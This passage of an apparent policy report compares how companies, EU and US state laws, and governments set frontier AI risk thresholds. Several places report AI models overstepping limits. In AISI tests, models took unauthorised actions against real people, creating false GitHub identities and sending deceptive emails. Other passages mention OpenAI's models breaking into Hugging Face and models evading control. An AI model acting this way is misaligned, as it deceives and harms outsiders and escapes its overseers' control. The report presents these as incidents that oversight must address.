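The Dumfries House Principles, published on 4 December 2026, are broader still. They grew out of a meeting that King Charles III convened in Scotland in September, followed by confidential talks run by the Ditchley Foundation, a British foundation that hosts policy discussions. The foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) says the aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system".

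It is not entirely clear who has signed. The foundation lists Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the contributors' employers. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* cites a BBC report that calls several of these companies signatories. Contributing to a text is a weaker commitment than signing it, which will matter if anyone later accuses a company of breaking its word.

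The ten headline principles include "Prudence at the frontier is common sense" and a call for human accountability "where stakes are ultimate". None sets a level or requires an audit, and no organisation checks compliance, according to Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026). The text beneath the headlines includes more practical points, such as letting people ask a human to reconsider high-stakes decisions about health or justice in which AI played a part. The principles could help in deciding which harms a framework should cover, but a tester could not use them to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards.

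Over two and a half years, the industry's joint promises have become less specific about thresholds. The Seoul signatories had to say what risk they would not tolerate, while the 2026 agreements call for better supervision and good values without addressing what risk is intolerable.

### Do companies keep voluntary promises?

The best evidence concerns eight earlier commitments that the White House obtained from 15 companies in 2023. Apple joined them in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to let outsiders test their models, share information about dangers and protect unreleased model weights.

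Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. They then searched for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each of the 16 companies had done what each indicator described. They counted only companies' own disclosures, not leaks or press reports. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest at 83 per cent and Apple lowest at 13.

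Companies scored especially poorly on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 per cent. This category had three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff could access the weights. The sixteen companies earned eight of the 48 available points. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned all eight, out of a possible 15 for the five of them, and the other eleven earned none.

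These scores show that, more than a year after most of the companies had signed, an outsider often could not find out whether they had kept their word. They do not show that companies broke half their promises. A company that guards its weights well may say little about how, because details could help a thief. Some signatories, such as Salesforce and Palantir, train few models of their own and had less to protect. Only one of the eight commitments included a promise to report publicly. It is also unclear from the study whether the promises changed anything, since a company might have taken the same measures without them.

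The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, each scoring at least 60 per cent, so the other ten companies must have averaged no more than about 47 per cent. Membership may have helped, but the members are also among the largest developers, with the most staff to write safety documents and the most public attention.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, fit the kind of company making them, and let the public check the results, for instance through a report six months later. The Joint Commitment improves on the 2023 commitments by requiring each company to hire an outside auditor, but it otherwise repeats their faults. It does not define "robust", and it sets the same requirements for Anthropic and Nvidia, although Nvidia mainly sells chips. None of its four points requires companies to publish what the auditors find.

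### A standards body with independent auditors

A standards body could supply the shared measure that the Joint Commitment lacks. OpenAI confirmed in mid-September that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google, as The Straits Times (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. The planned name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The companies first wanted federal oversight of the body but now plan to go ahead without it and hope to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Not every large developer supports the idea. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reported that Zuckerberg had advised Trump against it.

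The planned authority is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA is a private organisation, but federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to it. A public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and approves most of its rules. Without government backing, the planned authority would lack most of FINRA's power, because a developer that left it could go on selling its AI models, whereas a broker that FINRA expels generally loses the right to do business with the public.

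The invented example of two developers, each with a business worth 8, shows why that power matters. In the prisoner's dilemma version, the expected penalty needed to deter a developer from being lax must exceed 1 if its rival is strict and 4 if its rival is lax. If auditors catch only one breach in three, the actual penalties must exceed 3 and 12. Losing a certificate that customers value might cost a developer more than 3, but it cannot cost 12 when the whole business is worth 8. A private body might therefore keep careful companies from becoming lax, provided their main competitors also belong to it.

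The body would also have to be independent of the companies that pay for it. *Principles for Good Governance in Corporate Standards*, an open letter prompted by experience with climate standards, asks standards bodies to publish their funding sources and to stop any single interest from dominating. It also says industry should have no part in choosing other groups' representatives, a test a safety authority would fail if its three founders picked the academics and campaigners on its board. The letter accepts that voluntary standards cannot replace well-enforced law.

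Auditors have a similar problem, because only six companies signed the Joint Commitment and an auditor that offends one of them could lose a large part of its market. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation will create meaningful oversight. A standards body could reduce the conflict of interest by collecting a fee from every member and assigning the auditors itself. It could give the auditors confidential test results and publish only whether a model had reached a level and whether its safeguards were adequate. Competitors would then have some of the assurance they need to stay careful without learning one another's secrets.

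### What competition law allows

Competing companies cannot freely agree on how quickly to develop their products. American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are harshest on competitors who fix prices or limit output. A concern for safety is not a complete defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body argued that competitive bidding would lead to cheap and dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself could be harmful. Courts are more tolerant of technical standards, and usually weigh their benefits against any damage to competition.

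The legal risk of common levels therefore depends on what the companies agree to. A shared procedure for testing models' hacking ability is fairly safe, because it helps customers compare products and leaves each company free to act on the result as it chooses. A shared minimum of safeguards is riskier, especially if small rivals cannot afford it. An agreement that nobody will train a more capable model until everyone is ready looks much like a limit on output. OpenAI's proposal of 30 November for shared limits on capability would be an agreement of this last kind if companies adopted it without a government.

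A lawsuit filed in September accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, potentially at the expense of paying subscribers, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Even a weak case could make companies' lawyers wary of joint safety work.

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubts the sincerity of companies that seek more regulation and an exemption at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Ferguson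 is the official most likely to challenge an agreement between developers, but he is also helping to supervise one as a vice chair of the White House task force that agreed the Joint Commitment's deadlines with the companies. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse and proposes structured safety talks instead.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors in November whether an exemption is necessary at all, and offered as one possible answer that existing law can already recognise genuine safety cooperation. This is probably right for shared tests and modest safeguards, and guidance from the antitrust agencies could remove much of the remaining doubt. A broad exemption would be hard to justify, because it would also protect agreements that mainly benefit the market leaders. Companies can each pause alone,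 as Anthropic and OpenAI have done, but if they want to bind one another to a pause, they would be much safer legally if a public authority ordered or approved it.

### Developers outside the group

A private agreement also does not bind anyone who declines to join. Moonshot AI signed neither the Seoul commitments nor the Joint Commitment. Anterola and colleagues roughly estimate that releasing the weights of its Kimi K3 would add more than 300 times as much yearly harm as vetted access to Mythos Preview. Six American companies could keep every promise they have made to one another without affecting the largest source of added harm in that comparison.

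Releasing weights is also a problem for companies inside the group. The Joint Commitment asks developers to monitor their models during deployment. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot monitor copies running on other people's computers, or recall them if a later test reveals a dangerous ability. Nvidia and Meta have both published weights. For such models, an agreed level would have to apply before release, and the auditor would have to finish by then.

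Smaller developers may want to join but distrust rules that their largest competitors wrote. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August that some already object to a US testing framework that the government discussed with leading companies but did not publish. A standards body could partly address this complaint by publishing its drafts, giving small developers a vote and making its tests free for anyone to use.

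An industry agreement would still need some way to reach companies that refuse to join. Large customers, insurers and cloud providers could each demand a certificate before doing business with a developer. But if the cloud providers agreed among themselves to turn away uncertified developers, they could face a lawsuit for organising a boycott. The pressure would be weakest on a company that gives its model weights away, because people can download the model and run it on their own machines without being the company's customers.

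## What happens when the law demands levels but companies write them?

A law can bind a company that would never join an industry agreement. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws on frontier AI, and *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank the American Enterprise Institute, counts Illinois as a third American state. These laws require developers to manage severe risks and explain how they do it, but none sets the levels, so developers choose the thresholds.

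### Europe's systemic risk tiers

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm. Providers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) sets out the code's safety and security requirements. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta, the most prominent developer that has not signed, must still obey the Act and can expect more requests for information than the signatories receive.

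A signatory must define "systemic risk tiers", the Code's name for levels, for four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For other systemic risks it may use a different test if tiers do not suit them. Each set of tiers must meet three conditions:

1. The developer defines them by what a model can do, though it may add other measures, such as the model's tendencies or an estimate of risk.
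2. They are measurable.
3. At least one tier lies beyond what the model has reached.

The third condition means that a developer must always have a tier its models have not reached. If a new model passes the top biological tier, for example, the developer has to write a higher one. It must also outline the safeguards each tier requires and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far.

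The developer then has to justify its tiers by showing how they keep each risk, and all the risks together, "acceptable". The Code does not define "acceptable" or set a maximum probability or amount of harm. It does require a safety margin that allows for improvements in the model after testing, tests that failed to draw out its full abilities, and safeguards that users might get around.

The developer also chooses the size of the margin, which can change the result. In a trial on biological weapons, Claude Opus 4.5 was just under Anthropic's twofold limit, and a margin of 2 per cent would have put it over.

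The developer also names the attackers its security is meant to keep out, who must include insiders and outsiders not working for a state. But a model is exempt from the Code's security requirements if anyone has published the weights of a more capable one. This makes sense for a single model, since a thief would gain little by stealing it, but it also means that every weaker model becomes exempt whenever a powerful one is released openly.

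### Who reviews a European tier

Under the Code, the developer first judges the risk itself and may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and assess the risk again. Within five business days of approving its framework, it gives an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. By the time it releases a model, it must also submit a report that explains why the risk is acceptable, what margin it used and what would invalidate that reasoning. The report includes the relevant test results and at least five random samples from each test. The public gets a summary only where publication helps to assess or reduce the risk.

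The AI Office does not have to approve a tier before the developer uses it. But it has been able to enforce the Act against these providers since 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced. According to Christoph, the office can first demand documents, then evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and finally require changes, which in the most extreme case means taking the model off the market. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3 per cent would be more than €9 billion.

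Shortly before these powers began, the Digital Omnibus amendments postponed many of the Act's duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The amendments did not change the August 2026 start date for the powers over general-purpose models (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

The Commission has grounds to challenge a weak tier, even one that a signatory has followed exactly, because signing the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, the tiers must be "appropriate", and the framework must be at least state of the art. It could cite competitors' policies in such a challenge, since Stelling and colleagues found many good practices that only some companies had adopted. However, the state of the art depends partly on what the industry does, so this standard is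 less useful where all the companies are weak, as they were on stating how much risk they would tolerate.

The office also needs people who can argue with a developer about its own model. Christoph considers the office badly under-resourced and cites the think tank Pour Demain, which recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A panel of 60 independent scientists supports the office, but the Digital Omnibus has given the office more products to supervise.

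### What counts as a catastrophe in American law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

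- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, has the same definition.

The definition sets a far smaller scale of harm than Anthropic's first policy did, but it is narrow in other respects. It probably excludes an attack on a hospital network in which a criminal gang directs a model step by step, because people are supervising the model. It probably also excludes a wave of 1,000 frauds costing $2 million each, because no single incident reaches $1 billion. Yet high-volume crime of this kind makes up most of the added harm in Anterola and colleagues' estimate.

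Information does not count towards catastrophic risk if the public can find it in much the same form in a source "other than a foundation model". So a developer cannot excuse its model's dangerous advice by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same advice. Anthropic chose the same rule for itself in 2023.

The legislators thus decided which harms matter but let companies decide how likely such a harm must be before a developer has to act.

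### What the framework must contain

Both states regulate developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but only those with yearly revenue above $500 million need a framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, secures unreleased weights, responds to incidents and manages the risk from its internal use of models. The thresholds "may include" several tiers, so a framework with a single level would satisfy California's law.

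The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follows California closely but requires developers to describe these subjects "in detail". It creates a developer-funded office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office can add reporting requirements and write rules to implement the act, but the act doesn't expressly allow it to set thresholds.

| | European Code and AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
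|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | Measurable tiers, at least one of them not yet reached | Thresholds; more than one tier is optional | As in California |
| Changing the framework | Record how and why; send it to the AI Office within five business days | Publish material changes with a justification within 30 days | As in California |
| Reporting a serious incident | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
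| Maximum penalty | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Start date | Enforcement began on 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the European maximum is $300 million, or 300 times the Californian one.

Legislators in both states had considered larger penalties. Late amendments cut California's maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that the bill was weakened after lobbying by the technology industry. New York's penalties were originally $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

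### Two biological thresholds, both lawful

Suppose two large developers, A and B, each finish a model with the same abilities. A adapts its biological threshold from Microsoft's framework, which METR quotes. It must add safeguards if the model gives "meaningful uplift" to someone with a science education who is trying to make a known weapon. A counts the uplift as meaningful if the model doubles the success rate achieved with an internet search. B borrows from Meta's framework and acts only if the model would "uniquely enable" a small, moderately skilled group to succeed. B also looks for a doubling, but it compares its model with the best tool already available, including other companies' models.

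In a trial with a harmless substitute for the dangerous laboratory work, 10 per cent of science graduates succeed with an internet search, 20 per cent with the best rival model and 25 per cent with the new one. A compares its model with the internet search, divides 25 by 10 and gets 2.5, which crosses the threshold. B compares its model with the best rival, divides 25 by 20 and gets 1.25, which does not. A delays its release for two months to build better filters, while B releases at once.

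Under SB 53, companies A and B both comply if they publish their frameworks, follow them and describe their results honestly. The state attorney general can seek a penalty when a large developer fails to publish a required document, makes a misleading statement, does not report an incident, or "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The list does not include setting a weak threshold. If A releases its model two weeks before the filters are ready, it could owe $1 million, while B would owe nothing for releasing an equally dangerous model with no new filters.

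A can also lawfully release the model if it adopts B's comparison and publishes the new framework with a justification within 30 days. No official has to find the justification convincing. As the clause is written, the 30 days run from the change, so A could use the weaker threshold for several weeks before outsiders learn of it.

A prosecutor might object that B's comparison with rival chatbots conflicts with the law's definition of catastrophic risk. That case would be hard to win, because the law requires B to describe how it approaches thresholds, and B has done so. According to an analysis prepared for the California State Assembly, an earlier draft of the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these plans".

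New York came closer to a rule that would have caught B. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended act, which she signed in March 2026, has no such prohibition.

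In Europe, B would have to defend its comparison to the AI Office, add a safety margin and hand over the trial results. The office could then run its own tests and order B to add filters. Until it did, A and B could keep using their different tiers.

These rules also create an incentive to promise less. A company's lawyers will see that the company risks breaking each precise commitment it makes, and that it can avoid this risk by staying vague. In a prisoner's dilemma between developers, a company will be deterred from undercutting a strict rival only if there is a penalty for being lax, and SB 53 has no penalty for choosing a lax level.

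The law has more effect in an assurance game, where each company is willing to take precautions if it trusts its rivals to do the same. Companies have more reason to believe a rival's published framework when the attorney general can sue over a breach.

### Where verification stops

The phrase "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote for Governor Gavin Newsom after he vetoed a stricter bill. SB 53 relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report. Developers publish their frameworks and, with each new model, a summary of their risk assessments, but they may redact trade secrets and security details. Every three months or so, they also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from their internal use of models. The act gives no agency the power to test a model. Developers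 must describe how they use outside assessors but need not hire any. An earlier draft would have required annual outside audits from 2030.

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research organisation, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to implement the law. It argues that California needs stronger arrangements for evaluating models, fuller reporting of serious incidents, and a response to AI systems that automate AI research. It also treats how detailed a framework must be as a choice the state still has to make, ten months after developers had to start publishing them. The study favours the law's approach, which makes its list of gaps more persuasive. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote it, also co-led the earlier California report and has since joined Anthropic.

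SB 53's incident-reporting rules did not cover the 2026 hack by OpenAI's models (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called that a mistake. Under the act, losing control of a model is a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Late changes had limited some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to a California State Assembly analysis from September 2025. The European Code requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, whether or not it injures anyone.

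Even when a Californian developer reports an incident, the public may learn little. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised totals, starting in January 2027. California has since passed legislation to certify independent AI auditors, but the registry is not due until 2029, according to de Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*.

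### Learning first, or lowering the bar

Singer and colleagues argue that legislators may entrench a bad rule if they act early, but that a serious harm may come first if they wait. They defend the arrangement because disclosure gives legislators evidence while the companies, which have most of the expertise, try different methods. This argument is stronger for tests and safeguards than for how much risk the public should bear, which another year of frameworks will not settle.

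The laws also improve on the voluntary commitments of 2023, when outsiders often could not tell whether a company had kept its word. A false statement about catastrophic risk is now unlawful unless the company made it reasonably and in good faith. Employees who assess these risks can report a danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, and their employer may not punish them for it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* records that Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, so companies that operate nationally face fairly consistent duties.

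If disclosure is a first stage, someone has to be responsible for the second. SB 53 requires a yearly review of who counts as a frontier developer, but not of whether the developers' thresholds are good enough. New York's office will be able to recommend any change to the state's act in annual reports that begin in 2028.

Critics fear that companies will use the time to weaken their levels. The most obvious candidate is Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped cyberattacks less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The rewrite is poor evidence that Anthropic lowered a level the law had made binding, because the company treats that policy as voluntary. Its separate Frontier Compliance Framework, written for SB 53 in December 2025, covers cyberattacks, and as a signatory of the European Code, Anthropic must also have measurable cyber tiers. The rewrite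 shows, however, that a company can keep its legal duties in one document and its best-known promises in another. California's penalty for breaking a framework applies to the document containing the legal duties.

Changes can also go the other way. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026 after its models broke into Hugging Face, and a fixed statutory text might have slowed the rewrite. Neither company's revision is evidence of the laws' effect, because both companies had already revised their policies before any law required such policies.

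A template from METR (2025) is better evidence of how little the required outline guarantees. METR released it in November 2025 for any developer to adapt, drawing mainly on the European Code and secondarily on SB 53 and existing company policies. METR warned that the template might not fully comply with the Code or SB 53, and said it did not believe the template "reduces risks to acceptable levels".

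## Should a government write the levels itself?

A government could write the levels itself and make every developer follow them, instead of supervising levels that companies write. The main argument for this is legitimacy. How much danger to accept is a value judgement, and much of the danger falls on people outside the company. Democracies usually settle such questions through officials whom voters can replace and laws that courts can enforce, whereas a company's directors answer mainly to its owners.

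Under this argument, a legislature could still leave the design of the tests to a private body. An agency's staff are unelected, so the legitimacy of their decisions depends on a statute and on the public's chance to comment on a draft rule, read the final version and challenge it in court.

### How other industries decide

*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a study by Behrens and Özcan for the think tank the Centre for Future Generations, compares AI with nuclear energy, aviation, food and medicines. Behrens and Özcan find that government agencies in those industries commonly define the acceptable level of risk by weighing a technology's benefits against its possible harm. Companies must then show that their products are safe enough, and government or third-party inspectors check them at the start and periodically afterwards.

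| Industry and country | What the regulator sets | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy, United States | Chance of reactor failure below one in 10,000 per reactor-year, and of a large radioactive release below one in a million | Show that the plant stays below both figures and keep the safety analysis up to date |
| Nuclear energy, France | Chance of reactor failure below one in 100,000 per reactor-year | Submit regular safety reviews, especially after changing a plant |
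| Nuclear energy, Britain | Risk as low as reasonably practicable; fixed numbers matter less | Argue in a safety case that reducing the risk further would cost far too much for the benefit |
| Food, United States | Daily intakes for chemicals and residue limits for pesticides | Register, follow manufacturing standards and accept inspections |

The US Food and Drug Administration weighs each drug's benefits against its risks rather than applying a single risk limit to all medicines. It therefore tolerates harsher side effects in a cancer treatment than in a headache pill.

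An agency that licenses a whole industry can also control the total risk, which an AI developer that sets its own level cannot do. If the roughly 94 working reactors in the United States were all exactly at the American limit, the country could expect one reactor failure about every 106 years. France's 57 reactors, at the French limit, would have one about every 1,750 years. If the number of reactors doubled, either regulator could halve the limit for each reactor to keep the total risk the same.

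The comparison is good evidence about who usually decides, but weaker evidence that a fixed number would work for AI. Engineers estimate a reactor's chance of failure partly from long records of how often pumps, valves and power supplies break down, and no similar records exist for AI models. The British method may be easier to copy because it specifies what the operator has to prove without depending on one figure, but the regulator has to do more because it must judge each plant individually.

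Behrens and Özcan deliberately chose industries with well-developed systems, and they wrote before California's law and the European Code existed. Governments also do not write the levels in every dangerous industry. RAND reviewed seven American security regimes and found that federal agencies ran some and industry consortia ran others.

Regulators also often acted only after a disaster. The United States introduced safety rules for federally owned dams in 1978, after several failures, including the Teton Dam collapse in 1976. Behrens and Özcan want AI thresholds set before a comparable disaster. That would spare people who would otherwise be harmed, but officials would have to set the first levels with much less evidence than the dam inspectors had.

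### A federal hazard scale

The closest American proposal to this model is *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, which appeared in November 2026 and names no author. It has three parts.

1. **A common hazard scale.** The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence, national security and health agencies would together set AI hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test them against real incidents and publish them within six months, with a plan for putting them into effect.
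2. **Resident examiners.** A team of federal examiners would work inside each company that develops the most advanced models. They would have full access to its buildings and models, and would check while a model is being built whether its safeguards match its level and protect it from theft and misuse. They would deal only with national security and leave business decisions and content moderation alone.
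3. **Accountability for defence AI.** Models for high-risk military and intelligence work would need documented risk assessments and independent tests before use. Contractors would have to disclose known risks and serious incidents, and those that knowingly hid a danger or recklessly ignored warnings could face civil liability.

Each part is based on something the government already does. The examiners resemble the officials who supervise large banks and nuclear plants from the inside, and the Pentagon staff who watch weapons being made in contractors' factories. The scale is based on the biosafety levels and on the Energy Department's nuclear hazard categories, which sort facilities by whether an accident could cause harm beyond the site, across the site, or only close to where it happens.

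A nuclear facility's category depends mainly on the type and amount of radioactive material it holds, and doesn't account for its safety equipment. The equivalent for AI would be to grade a model with its filters off and then prescribe safeguards for that grade. This would suit models whose danger depends heavily on who can use them. Two equally capable models would get the same grade, and the safeguards for a high grade could rule out publishing the weights. But a model's abilities are harder to measure than a quantity of plutonium, because testers have to draw them out and may miss some.

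The biosafety precedent is less encouraging about speed. The last two editions of the laboratory manual came out eleven years apart, and the manual is only advisory. The AI proposal would give agencies six months to write rules that companies must obey.

It also leaves out automated AI research, a danger for which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have thresholds. A separate plan from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation would partly fill that gap by making companies disclose how they use AI to build new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

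The proposal's largest omission is a figure for tolerable risk, and it does not specify who would choose one. In practice, the agencies that write the levels would choose it, and most of the agencies the proposal lists are security bodies that do much of their work in secret. The proposal also spells out penalties only for defence AI.

### Expertise, speed and pressure

Governments may not know enough to write good levels. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, raised this problem in its comments on OpenAI's plan for a federal framework. The plan's most important requirements depend on a supply of certified assessors and on methods that do not yet exist, including ways to measure loss of control and self-improvement. The institute expects both to take several years to build. If officials develop the methods with the companies they will be measuring, they also risk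 adopting those companies' assumptions.

Some governments can already test advanced models, as Britain's AISI does, but the work is hard. Nolan reported for Fortune that models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during tests in July 2026, for which AISI had deliberately provided internet access and disabled the cyber safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. The models created false identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sent deceptive emails to people who maintain software there. AISI is now building new network controls. An agency that tests dangerous models needs containment as good as it would demand from a developer.

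A government can draw on outside expertise when it writes the levels. In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published a blueprint for federal standards that every developer's framework would have to meet. Officials would revise the standards in cycles, using the best industry practice, the government's own analysis and independent experts. Government examiners would check compliance at first, and accredited private verifiers would join them only once the market for such services was strong enough to resist control by the companies being checked. This answers much of the objection about expertise, because companies would supply evidence without deciding how much risk is acceptable. Officials would still need to be able to recognise when a company's answer is self-serving.

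Speed is a harder problem. An American agency that wants to set binding rules must normally publish a draft, consider comments and be ready to defend the result in court, which often takes more than a year. Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview in 134 days. Agencies can issue guidance faster, but developers do not have to follow it. The procedures that slow an agency down also help make its decisions legitimate, so a government cannot simply drop them to keep up.

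Politicians may also weaken the levels, or use them for other purposes. Safety standards are under political pressure in the nuclear industry, which advocates often hold up as a model. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) documents efforts to fast-track nuclear projects and lower long-established regulatory standards so that new plants can power AI. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider the assumptions behind its radiation limits. A president could do the same to a new AI office more easily than to a regulator with five decades of experience.

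The companies can apply pressure too. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google saw a draft of the administration's testing framework and sent joint comments, according to a Politico report cited in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). They asked to keep comparing versions of a model during development without government interference, and the White House agreed. The request may well have been sensible, but smaller developers and the public had no draft to comment on.

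Companies that write their own levels have all the influence that a captured regulator would give them, so the risk of capture is not a reason to leave the work to industry, although critics of government levels often treat it as one. But a captured rule, unlike self-regulation, has the force of law, so it can keep out competitors and may override stricter rules elsewhere. This danger is a reason to publish drafts, restrict officials from moving straight into jobs at the companies they supervise, and let other authorities set stricter levels.

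### The unpublished American thresholds

In 2026, the US government began deciding which models were too dangerous before it had written any levels. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and it allowed them back on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026). The government also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. A scheme of levels would normally have offered steps short of withdrawal, such as limiting a model to vetted users.

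An executive order from the same month directed officials to create a voluntary review of frontier models. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered", and the tests behind that decision may be classified. On 4 August, more than seven weeks after the withdrawal, leading AI companies met officials at the White House and agreed to the resulting framework, which the administration did not publish.

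Nolan pieced together its main features from reports and a person familiar with the briefing:

- It covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk, but the briefing did not clearly define either condition.
- A developer may hand over a nearly finished model for up to 30 days before release. Officials from several parts of the government review it.
- The model stays in a secure environment during the review, and the company's own staff have limited access to it.
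- Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework.

The limit on staff access is stricter than much of what companies have promised, since it restricts internal use during the review. Leaving out open-weight models is harder to defend, because they include models from Moonshot AI and other Chinese developers that most worry Washington.

All the public knows about the levels in the August framework is that the harms concern national security and that a developer may submit its model for review. Nothing public describes a higher or lower level, or the safeguards a reviewed model needs. As far as outsiders can tell, the framework has a single threshold, and its position is not public.

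### What secrecy does to a scheme of levels

Officials have good reasons to keep some details private, but they can still publish the threshold. Published test questions on biological weapons could help an attacker, and a developer could train its model to do well on a published test. Intelligence about which groups are seeking such weapons also has to stay secret. OpenAI announced that Astra had reached its Critical level for cyberattacks and explained what that level means, without publishing the flaws Astra had found. Similarly, American bank regulators publish how much capital a bank must hold but keep their examiners' ratings confidential.

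A developer cannot plan for a secret threshold. If a company does not know which abilities will put its model over the threshold, it cannot build the right safeguards during training, and it may find out only days before launch. Secrecy also favours the largest developers, because companies that took part in the White House briefing know more than those that did not.

It also weakens assurance between rivals. In the invented assurance game, developer A should be strict if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to be strict. Suppose A starts at 60 per cent and then learns that B's model has passed a government review. If strict developers always pass and lax ones pass half the time, A's estimate rises to 75 per cent, which is high enough for A to be strict. If lax developers pass 95 per cent of the time, it rises only to about 61 per cent, which is too low. A sees the same announcement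 in both cases, so it cannot tell which estimate to use without knowing how demanding the review is.

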